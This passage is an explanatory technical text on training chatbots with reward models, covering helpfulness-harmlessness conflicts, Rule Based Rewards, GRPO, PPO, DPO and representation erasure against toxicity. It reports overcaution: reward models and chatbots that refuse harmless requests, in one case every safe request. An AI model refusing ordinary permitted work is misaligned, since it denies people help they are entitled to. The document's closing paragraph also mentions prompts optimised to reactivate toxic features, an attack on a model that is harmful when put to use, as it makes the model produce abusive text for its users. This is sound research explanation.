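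A single score also can't represent preferences that go in a circle. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), on training AI agents that use tools, gives an example in which a language model compared four replies. The fourth beat the first and the first beat the second, but the second tied with the fourth. The researchers still ranked the replies by counting each one's wins, which put a refusal second even though the request was harmless.

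Reward models also learn only from the kinds of reply that appear in the comparisons. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI report that the first chatbot they trained with a reward model based on careful human ratings refused every safe request in their evaluation. Only a third of the safe requests in the data came with a refusal that annotators had ranked low, so the reward model had seen three times as many good refusals as bad ones. It scored a needless refusal almost as high as a helpful answer. The safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set, but that was enough to cause the problem. They fixed it by adding a bad refusal to every safe request.

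Reward models can also inherit bias from their data, including the dialect bias that Mire and colleagues measured.

### Why two aims conflict

The table below gives invented scores for three replies to the question about the wine stain. The last two columns show scores from reward models that were each trained on only one kind of comparison.

| Reply | Classifier (1 − p) | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model |
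|---|---|---|---|
| "Blot it, then cover it with salt." | 0.98 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| "Any idiot knows to use salt." | 0.06 | 0.7 | −1.6 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.99 | −1.4 | 1.3 |

The helpfulness model scores the insult above the refusal because the insult at least contains advice. The harmlessness model scores the refusal above the friendly answer. A developer who wants friendly answers to ordinary questions and refusals of harmful requests might train one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. That model has to distinguish the two kinds of request to score replies correctly.

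Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's data, which covers dangerous help as well as toxic language. They trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. Models trained on only one aim did much worse than chance on the other, so they had learned a preference that was systematically wrong for that aim. A detailed answer, for example, often wins a helpfulness comparison but loses a harmlessness comparison when the request is for help with a robbery.

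Mixtures worked much better, particularly in large models. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in their largest (52 billion). They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

### Inside 54 reward models

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for the conflict inside the models. They trained six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, separately on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half, and both together. Three runs of each combination gave 54 reward models, which they tested on pairs and larger sets of replies from three public benchmarks. Harm again has the broad sense here, though one of the tests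 covers only offensive requests.

The table shows how often the models gave the correct reply the highest score:

| Correct behaviour | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an offensive request | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Refuse a dangerous request | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Answer a safe question that contains alarming words (XSTest) | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
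| Answer a safe question that sounds alarming (RM-Bench) | 91.7% | 11.6% | 57.8% |

XSTest contains questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The models trained only on harmlessness preferred the wrong reply to such questions about 94% of the time, so a chatbot trained on their scores would learn to refuse them. The jointly trained models kept most of their ability to reject offensive requests but lost more than half of their ability to reject dangerous ones. Testing them only on offensive language would have made them look much safer than they were.

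Tanwar and Atanasova measure what joint training loses by taking the test items that at least one of the two specialised models gets right and calculating the share that the jointly trained model also gets right. They call this share retention. It averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks. Retention was high for simple behaviour, reaching 0.96 on one set of ordinary instructions and 0.87 on refusing offensive requests. It fell to about 0.24 on some tests where the worse reply looks good but doesn't follow the instruction.

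Retention is a demanding standard because it compares one model with whichever of two others was right on each item. The specialised models often make opposite choices, so on many pairs one of them is right only because it consistently favours one kind of reply. For example, on one of the tests with a deceptively good reply, the harmlessness-only models scored 74% and the helpfulness-only models scored 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model harder to fool, but the harmlessness-only models may just favour plainer replies, since they also preferred the worse reply in 82% of the easiest pairs of replies to ordinary instructions.

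The researchers then looked for the neurons, small units inside the network, that mattered most for each aim. They chose those whose average activity on that aim's data was in the top tenth, and switched them off by setting their activity to zero. In harmlessness-only models, switching off the harmlessness neurons lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 percentage points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In helpfulness-only models, switching off the helpfulness neurons lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5.

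The researchers conclude that the neurons for each aim also suppress the other aim, but general damage to the model could explain some of the gains. Switching off the harmlessness neurons raised accuracy on XSTest's safe questions from 5.8% to about 33% and lowered it on the harmful questions from 98.7% to about 71%. Both figures moved towards the 50% that a model would get by choosing at random.

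About half of the neurons important for helpfulness and harmlessness were the same, compared with 30% when the researchers picked neurons at random from the same layers. Switching off these shared neurons in the jointly trained models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons that mattered for only one aim lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

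The researchers also copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialised model into the jointly trained one. They scored the result +1 if the two copies changed the jointly trained model's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with 0.38 for random neurons, which suggests that helpfulness and harmlessness compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, too close to zero to show much.

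The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, and size may matter a great deal. On held-out comparisons from HH-RLHF, the jointly trained version of the smallest SmolLM2 model was about six points less accurate than the average of its specialised versions, but for the largest the gap was only about one point. GPT-2 showed no such trend. The faulty labels in HH-RLHF may also have affected the results. The experiment is good evidence of a conflict in small reward models trained on HH-RLHF, but it doesn't measure how strong the conflict is in the reward models behind current chatbots.

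### Llama 2's switching rule

One way to avoid the conflict is to train a separate reward model for each aim and combine their scores afterwards. Safe RLHF does this with a "cost model" for harm. Meta did the same for Llama 2 in 2023, training a helpfulness model and a safety model from the same chatbot on different mixtures of data, with "safety" covering harm in the broad sense.

Meta trained its helpfulness and safety models partly on each other's kind of comparisons. Helpfulness data made up 10% of the safety model's training mixture, which made that model more accurate on pairs in which both replies were safe. Anthropic's single-aim models had scored below chance on each other's tests, and the mixed data is probably why Meta's did not. On helpfulness pairs in which annotators judged one reply significantly better, the helpfulness model agreed with them 81% of the time and the safety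 model 65%.

Both models' scores lie between 0 and 1 once the logistic function has converted them. Writing R_s for the safety score and R_h for the helpfulness score, the rule for combining them is

R_c(x, y) = R_s(x, y) if the prompt has a safety tag or R_s(x, y) < 0.15,
R_c(x, y) = R_h(x, y) otherwise.

Meta had tagged the prompts that might draw out an unsafe reply. The score R_c measures only safety for replies to those prompts and for any other reply that looks clearly unsafe. For all remaining replies, it measures helpfulness. Before using R_c as a reward, the training program reverses the logistic function and rescales the scores to a standard average and spread, which makes training more stable.

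Suppose a user asks an untagged question about wine stains. A rude answer scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety, so its combined score is 0.10. A friendly answer scores 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety, so its combined score is 0.70. But if the rude answer's safety score were 0.16, its combined score would be 0.80, higher than the friendly answer's.

On Meta's safety test, the 0.15 threshold missed 45% of the unsafe replies, though 89% of the replies that scored below it were unsafe. The safety tags offer some protection against the missed replies, but they also bring back the problem of empty refusals, because a reply to a tagged prompt earns no reward for being useful.

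### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues kept a reward model for helpfulness but replaced the learned safety score with written rules. Their policy covers sexual content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Under it, the chatbot should comply with safe requests, refuse most harmful ones briefly, and take more care when refusing requests about self-harm.

The researchers broke the policy into simple statements about a reply, such as that it contains an apology, that it refuses or that it criticises the user. A language model acting as a grader reads the reply and gives the probability that each statement is true. Combinations of statements place the reply in one of five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed", and the probabilities of these classes count as well. If φ_i is one of these probabilities and w_i its weight, the reward is

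R_total(x, y) = R_rm(x, y) + Σ w_i φ_i(x, y),

where R_rm is the score from the helpfulness model. The statements and weights depend on the type of response that the request calls for. "Refuses" can therefore add to the reward when a user asks for racist abuse and subtract from it when a user asks about wine stains.

Here is how the sum might look for a request to write a hateful message, again with invented numbers:

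| Reply | Helpfulness model | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the message | 1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Refuses and calls the request reprehensible | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Refuses briefly and politely | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The helpfulness model alone would score the hateful message above the two refusals. Adding the rules reverses that order and also rewards the chatbot more for refusing without scolding the user.

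To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that called for a brief refusal, these might be one ideal reply, two flawed refusals and one reply with the forbidden content. The policy determines how they should rank. Whenever reply a should rank above reply b, the loss is

L = max(0, 1 + R_total(x, b) − R_total(x, a)).

This is a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the better reply's total is at least 1 higher than the other's. If the better reply has a total of 1.2 and the other has −0.3, the hinge loss is zero, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would still be 0.20 and training would keep widening the gap. If the totals were swapped, the hinge loss would be 2.5. Each response type has only about 20 weights to fit, which takes a few minutes on a laptop.

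The researchers refined the grader's instructions using just 518 human-labelled replies. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, compared with 44% for the smallest. Smaller graders also made the finished chatbot over-refuse more often.

The researchers compared three chatbots of roughly GPT-4's size. Members of the team judged the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them:

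| Source of the reward | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness comparisons and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness comparisons and written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The middle row uses the corrected human ratings, with the bad refusals added. Written rules produced slightly less safety than those ratings but avoided most of the needless refusals. The test used only 353 prompts, but the automatic evaluations showed a similar pattern. The results cover harm broadly, so they don't show how much the rules reduced insults or hate speech specifically.

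Rules are also quicker to correct. In one of the team's experiments, some annotators favoured replies that referred people considering self-harm to an American suicide hotline, which does not help users elsewhere. Fixing a preference like that in human data can mean collecting new ratings, but a developer can edit a rule and apply it to every reply at once. The method suits behaviour that people can describe in simple statements, so it is much easier to check whether a reply contains a slur than whether it is subtly demeaning. Any bias in the grader also biases the reward.

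### Combined rewards since 2025

OpenAI has published the formula it used for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe one reward model that scores safety s from 0 to 1 and another that scores helpfulness h on the same scale. The reward is their product:

r = h · s.

A seriously unsafe reply has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward, however helpful it is. "I can't help with that" is safe but gets little reward because its helpfulness is low. A refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative can get more, since the helpfulness model also counts indirect help. The safety score falls with the severity of the violation, so the formula avoids the sudden jump at Llama 2's threshold. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5 and may train them differently.

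Qwen3Guard fixed its over-refusing chatbot by adding a model that scores helpfulness. An unsafe reply gets −10 and a refusal gets −5, or the reply's helpfulness score if that is lower. Any other reply gets its helpfulness score. The refusal rate dropped from 96.6% to 5.3%. One judge rated 98.1% of the new chatbot's replies safe and the other 86.5%, so how much safety it lost depends on the judge. The refusal penalty applies even when the request is harmful, so the highest-scoring reply to a harmful request engages with the user without giving dangerous help.

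Other researchers vary the scoring method with the prompt. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) takes the reward from OpenAI's moderation classifier when a prompt is harmful and from a general reward model when it is harmless. This gave a better balance between safety and refusals than using the general reward model for every prompt. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a reward similar to Rule Based Rewards, but with Qwen3Guard as the grader. A safe reply to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points. On a prompt that is merely sensitive, a safe reply earns 0.5 and complying with the request earns another 1.0, so a refusal loses most of the reward.

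Someone has to choose numbers for all these formulas, and a poor choice can spoil the training. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies models that read images as well as text, adds weighted scores for safety and helpfulness and subtracts a penalty for over-refusal. When the researchers gave safety and over-refusal similar weights, the model alternated between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. They had to make the safety weight much larger than the over-refusal weight.

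## Training the chatbot against the reward

Training starts with two copies of the same chatbot. One copy, the policy, changes during training. The other, the reference model, stays fixed so that the training program can measure how much the policy has changed. The procedure is much the same whether the reward comes from a small toxicity classifier, a guard model or a reward model trained on comparisons.

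### One training step

Each training step generates one or more responses to every prompt in a batch, usually of perhaps a few hundred prompts, then scores the responses and updates the policy. Before the update, the training program calculates each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the expected reward for that prompt. The update raises the probability of the tokens in responses with positive advantages and lowers it for those with negative advantages. The KL penalty, which is either part of the update or deducted from the reward, pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

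The updated chatbot then answers the next batch, so the scorer always rates the chatbot's current behaviour. If the chatbot has replaced open insults with sarcasm, the scorer will rate sarcastic replies in the next batch.

The program needs the comparison because a reward of 1 minus a probability is never negative. If the program used the raw reward, an insult that received a reward of 0.06 would become slightly more probable every time the policy generated it. Over many samples, the insult would still become less probable because polite replies would gain more, but training would be slow and erratic.

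The update follows the policy gradient,

∇J = E[ Σ A · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ],

where E is an average over sampled responses, the sum runs over the tokens yₜ of a response, y₍<t₎ is the text before each token, and A is the advantage. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that token more probable. A negative advantage moves them the other way.

Methods differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward. Faal and Schmitt had GPT-2 write a second response by always choosing the most probable token, then subtracted that response's reward from the first response's reward. If the second response is polite and has a reward of 0.98, a rude first response with a reward of 0.06 has an advantage of −0.92.

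### Choosing the prompts

A reward can only change behaviour that the prompts bring out. Suppose a chatbot gives a toxic response to an ordinary question once in 1,000 times. If it writes eight responses to each question, only 0.8% of questions will produce a toxic response to learn from. With prompts that provoke a toxic response 30% of the time, the figure is 94%. Developers therefore include many prompts from red-teaming, such as insults aimed at the chatbot or requests for racist jokes.

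Training on those prompts alone would favour a chatbot that refuses everything or avoids whole subjects. Borderline prompts counteract this, but only if the reward also counts helpfulness. Examples include a history question that quotes a slur, a request for a villain's threatening speech, and a furious message from a customer who needs a refund. Ordinary prompts, such as the question about the wine stain, ensure that the same reward also scores the chatbot's everyday behaviour.

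The right proportions depend on the chatbot, so a developer has to find them by experiment. One way is to start with a sizeable share of each kind and use prompts kept out of training to track toxic replies to provocations, refusals of borderline requests, and the quality of ordinary answers. If refusals start to rise, the developer can add borderline prompts. The mix also needs to change as training succeeds. Once the chatbot answers a provocation toxically only 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses will contain no toxic reply, so the developer needs new provocations.

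### What the KL penalty does to the result

With the penalty included, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Some methods also impose a constraint, such as a cap on average harm.

A program can apply the penalty by subtracting β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) from each response's reward. Suppose β is 0.05 and a response is 20 times as probable as under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.15 and a reward of 0.98 becomes 0.83.

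The objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Take a reference model that answers the wine question politely nine times in ten, for a reward of 0.98, and rudely one time in ten, for 0.06. The best policy then depends on β:

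| β | Probability of the rude reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% |

A weaker penalty makes insults rarer, but their probability never reaches zero. A very weak penalty also gives tiny differences in score too much influence. If useful advice scores 0.98 and "I can't help with that" scores 0.99, a β of 0.1 raises the probability of the refusal relative to the advice by only about 10%. A β of 0.001 multiplies it by about 22,000. Real training doesn't reach the exact solution, but weakening the penalty still pushes the chatbot in the same directions.

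### PPO

Writing and scoring responses takes a lot of computation, so developers like to make several updates from each batch. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, and repeated updates can push it too far. PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, reduces this risk. For each token it computes the ratio

ρₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / π_old(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎),

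where π_old is the policy that wrote the batch. It then maximises the average of

min(ρₜ · Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ).

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range.

Suppose ε is 0.2, the word "idiot" had a probability of 10% when the policy wrote it, and its advantage is −0.8. When updates have lowered the probability to 8%, the ratio is 0.8 and the expression equals −0.64. Lowering the probability further leaves the expression at −0.64, so this token stops affecting the updates until the next batch. If an update meant for other tokens instead raises the probability of "idiot" to 15%, the ratio is 1.5 and the expression falls to −1.2, because the minimum takes the unclipped term. The token then still affects the updates, which push its probability back down. If ten batches in a row each cut the word's probability by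 a fifth, it would fall from 10% to about 1%.

PPO usually gets its advantages from a value function, a second network that reads the response so far and predicts the final reward. For the rude reply about wine, the prediction might be 0.85 after "Any", drop to 0.10 after "idiot", and then hardly change. "Idiot" would then get a large negative advantage, and "salt" one close to zero. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, in practice, PPO calculates advantages with Generalized Advantage Estimation, which combines these step-by-step changes with rewards further ahead.

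The value function has to learn its predictions during the same run, and if they are poor, training penalises the wrong words. The value function also takes up memory alongside the policy, the reference model and the scorer.

### GRPO with eight responses

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for training on mathematics. It does without the value function. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. The advantage of response i is

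Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + δ),

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in the response receives the same advantage.

Suppose a chatbot writes eight responses to an irritable question, and a safety classifier gives them the harm probabilities below. The eighth contains a sneer. The table compares a reward of 1 minus the probability with a reward that is 1 below a probability of 0.5 and 0 otherwise:

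| Response | Harm probability | Reward, 1 − p | Advantage | Reward with cut at 0.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | +0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.97 | +0.51 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.96 | +0.43 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.07 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.94 | +0.26 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.97 | +0.51 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −2.59 | 1 | 0 |

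With the graded reward, the mean is 0.909 and the standard deviation is 0.119. The sneering response scores 0.309 below the mean, so its advantage is about −2.6. The update sharply lowers the probability of its tokens and slightly raises the probability of the tokens in the six best responses. With the reward cut at 0.5, every advantage is zero, so the chatbot learns nothing about toxicity from this prompt.

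These figures use a standard deviation calculated with the number of responses as the divisor. Some programs use one less, which would give −2.43 for the eighth response and +0.56 for the first. The estimate depends on that convention as well as on the group's size and the variety of its rewards (*OR Else*, 2026).

Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how bad a response is. If the eighth response were a death threat with a probability of 0.99, its advantage would be −2.64, almost the same as the sneer's. If all eight responses were polite, with seven scoring 0.02 and one scoring 0.03, the last would get −2.65, a larger penalty than the sneer's. Noise in the classifier's scores can therefore have as much effect as real abuse, especially late in training, when nearly all responses are clean.

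One proposed remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. The death threat would then get −0.83, the sneer −0.31 and the polite response −0.01. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, warns that this gives less weight to prompts on which only a few attempts succeed, which can be valuable to learn from. It also notes that GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt than other methods, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

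To update the policy, GRPO keeps PPO's clipped expression. For a group of G responses, the original version maximises

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ [min(ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · Dᵢₜ],

where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i and Dᵢₜ is the KL divergence at each token. The penalty is thus part of the objective, whereas PPO usually deducts it from the reward.

Dividing by length gives each token in a longer reply less effect on training. An insult in a 200-token reply gets a tenth of the push it would get in a 20-token reply with the same advantage, so a chatbot could unlearn insults in short replies faster than insults in long ones. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that many software libraries instead average over all the tokens in the group, so each token counts equally.

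Some researchers drop the KL penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does in training on mathematics. Optimizing the reward without the penalty is less risky there because a program can check each answer against the correct one. A toxicity classifier makes more mistakes, and a developer who removes the penalty relies much more heavily on the classifier.

### Quark and DPO

PPO needs a value function and careful tuning, and Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, looked for a simpler way to use a toxicity score. Their method still has the model write new text during training, and they class it as reinforcement learning. But it replaces the policy gradient with ordinary language-model training, in which the model learns to predict a given text. It repeats three stages:

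1. The model continues a set of prompts, and a classifier scores the results. These join a growing pool of earlier examples.
2. The program sorts the pool by score and divides it into five equal groups. Each group has its own label, a special token placed in the model's input.
3. The model trains on examples from all five groups, each with its label, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model.

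The model learns to produce text that matches each label, from the most toxic fifth to the least. In the next round it writes with the "least toxic" label, which adds better examples to the pool. After training, the developer always supplies that label. Quark also keeps training the model to produce toxic text after the "most toxic" label, so it relies on nobody using that label rather than trying to make toxic text improbable in general.

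DPO, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), goes further and does without both new samples and a separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution to the penalised objective. Rearranging that formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two replies' rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the chatbot itself:

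L = −log σ(β · log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β · log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))).

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. At first the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the polite reply 1.5 times as probable and the rude reply a tenth as probable. The loss then falls to 0.57, and further training keeps widening the gap between the two replies.

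However, the loss depends only on the gap between the polite and rude replies. It would be the same if the polite reply became half as probable and the rude one a thirtieth as probable. The lost probability would have to go to other replies, which might not appear in any pair.

DPO is much easier to run than PPO, which helps explain why Ali and colleagues and Li and colleagues used it in their toxicity experiments. But it trains on pairs fixed in advance, so if the chatbot stops using open insults and turns to sarcasm, DPO won't correct this unless the pairs contain sarcasm. A developer can collect comparisons on fresh replies from the newly trained chatbot, but that brings back some of the extra work of online training. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well the method generalises to unfamiliar prompts compared with an explicit reward model.

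### Results on GPT-2

In the same 2020 study that reduced toxic comments from GPT-2, Peng and colleagues also rewarded "normative" text, meaning text that describes behaviour in line with social norms. Non-normative text covers crime and violence as well as rudeness, so it is a broader category than toxic language. For two of their three collections of stories, they started from a classifier that had learned the distinction from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one. They first trained the smallest GPT-2 to write in the style of each collection, then trained it against the classifier. People judged the results:

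| Style of text | Non-normative before | Non-normative after | Reduction | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday stories | 58% | 23% | 61% | 50 |
| Fiction plots | 73% | 53% | 27% | 50 |
| Science fiction summaries | 27% | 18% | 31% | 300 |

Two of the tests used only 50 sentences, so the exact reductions are uncertain. But human judges confirmed that toxicity fell, which is more convincing than a higher score from the classifier that supplied the reward.

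Later studies focused on toxic language and used a larger GPT-2 with RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues' collection of web sentences. Lu and colleagues trained the model with PPO and with Quark on 85,000 prompts, taking the reward from Perspective. They tested it on 10,000 other prompts, all non-toxic. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) reports a similar test of DPO. The main measure, average maximum toxicity, is the highest Perspective score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over the prompts. Variety is the number of distinct word pairs relative to the length of the text.

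| Source | Model | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Original GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 0.85 |
| | PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 0.80 |
| | Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 0.80 |
| *TRACE Back from the Future* | Original GPT-2 | 0.385 | 25.4% | 0.87 |
| | DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 0.76 |

All three methods ended between 0.18 and 0.22, but the starting points differ. Lu and colleagues copied their figure for the original GPT-2 from a 2021 study. *TRACE Back from the Future* gives a much lower figure for what should be the same test and lists it beside the results for PPO and Quark. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* reprints these figures, so the fall it shows for PPO, from 25.4% to 4.4%, compares measurements from different studies. Perspective may have changed between those studies. Their estimates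 of how predictable the original GPT-2's text is also differ by more than a factor of two, so the models may have generated text under different settings. Toxicity fell a great deal from either starting point, but we can't tell from the table which method works best.

Human raters found a smaller reduction in toxicity than Perspective's scores showed, partly because the automatic measure counts only the worst of 25 continuations. Lu and colleagues asked people to compare continuations from Quark and the original GPT-2. They judged Quark's less toxic in 21% of pairs and GPT-2's less toxic in 7%, and saw no difference in the rest. When they compared Quark with PPO, they judged each less toxic in 12% of pairs. On creative-writing prompts, which neither model had trained on, they favoured Quark by 15% to 8%.

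DPO caused the largest loss of variety. The entropy of its continuations, a measure of how unpredictable they are, fell from 52 to 40. In Gemma-2B, a newer model from Google, DPO reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.359 to 0.222, but variety also fell from 0.86 to 0.74. *TRACE Back from the Future* suggests that the trained models' text is unusually predictable because it is repetitive, rather than better written. A model can avoid insults by relying on a narrow set of safe continuations, and a KL penalty reduces that tendency but doesn't eliminate it.

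### What changes inside the model

A detoxified copy of GPT-2 behaves very differently from the original, but their weights can be almost identical. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares a medium-sized GPT-2 before and after training with DPO.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. When the model's internal state matches a certain pattern, a neuron becomes active and adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to that state, which makes some tokens more probable. To find the neurons that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a simple classifier, or probe, that recognised toxic comments from GPT-2's internal state with 94% accuracy. They then looked for neurons whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. One promoted swearwords, and another promoted words such as "idiots" and "smug". Subtracting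 just one of these vectors from GPT-2's final state lowered its average toxicity score on especially provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors affect what GPT-2 writes.

For DPO, the researchers made 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation came from GPT-2 running normally and the rejected one from GPT-2 steered towards toxicity. Training on about 6,000 pairs was enough to lower the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, and GPT-2 became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

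DPO left the vectors that promote toxic words practically unchanged, but it reduced how strongly the neurons became active. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers had shifted the model's internal state away from the patterns that trigger those neurons. After the word "Holy", the most probable next word changed from a swearword to "cow", but the swearword was still the fourth most probable. To check this explanation, the researchers made seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate, and the toxicity score went back up to 0.458. They suspect that DPO left the vectors in place because of its KL penalty, which favours the smallest change that achieves the training goal.

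Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, later corrected part of this account. Andrew Lee, who led the first study, was one of them. They trained four models with DPO, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and measured how much of the improvement came from the toxic neurons. They took the original model, set the activity of its 256 most toxic neurons to the levels seen after DPO, and left everything else alone:

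| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the fall due to the 256 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

Quietening the toxic neurons explains only a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity. DPO slightly changed the activity of neurons throughout each model. As a result, a little over half of them pushed the internal state less towards toxicity and the rest pushed it more, which reduced the overall push towards toxicity. Some of the helpful changes came from greater activity in neurons that work against toxicity. When the researchers copied the activity of all the helpful neurons into the original models, toxicity fell about as far as with DPO, or further in two of the four. This changes the account of how DPO avoids toxic text,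 but the vectors in all four models remained nearly the same.

The researchers also imitated DPO by adjusting neuron activity directly, without training. In Llama, one setting matched DPO's toxicity score of 0.241 and left the model better at predicting ordinary text than DPO did. However, the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences shared fewer words with the originals.

### Trying to erase the toxic features

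If the toxic features survive training, a developer might try to remove them. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called REPO. It uses the same kind of pairs as DPO but applies them to the model's internal state instead of its output probabilities.

A small network, the discriminator, reads the internal state at every token and tries to tell whether the token comes from the toxic or the non-toxic continuation. The language model trains at the same time to make the discriminator fail. If the states for the two kinds of text become indistinguishable, the later parts of the model have nothing from which to build a toxic continuation. A model could also achieve this by turning all text into nonsense, so a second term keeps its predictions on non-toxic text close to the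 original model's. The language model minimises

α · L_retain − (1 − α) · L_dom,

where L_retain is the KL divergence from the original model on non-toxic text, L_dom is the discriminator's error, and α sets the balance. The minus sign means that the language model gains when the discriminator does worse.

On provocative prompts, REPO lowered the toxicity of GPT-2 medium from 0.513 to 0.206, while DPO lowered it to 0.224. For Gemma-2B, REPO lowered it from 0.486 to 0.215 and DPO to 0.244. Gemma's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge stayed at about 42% with either method. REPO's changes were concentrated in the later layers and on the toxic words themselves, while DPO's were weaker and more spread out. When the researchers applied the discriminator to averaged stretches of text instead of to each token separately, the changes spread to neighbouring words and the results got worse.

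REPO's advantage over DPO is small on normal prompts but can be large when someone tries to reactivate the toxic features. Prompts optimised to do this raised toxicity in the DPO version of GPT-2 to 0.660, above the original model's level, while the REPO version stayed at 0.208. The gap was much smaller in Gemma, with 0.269 for DPO and 0.217 for REPO.

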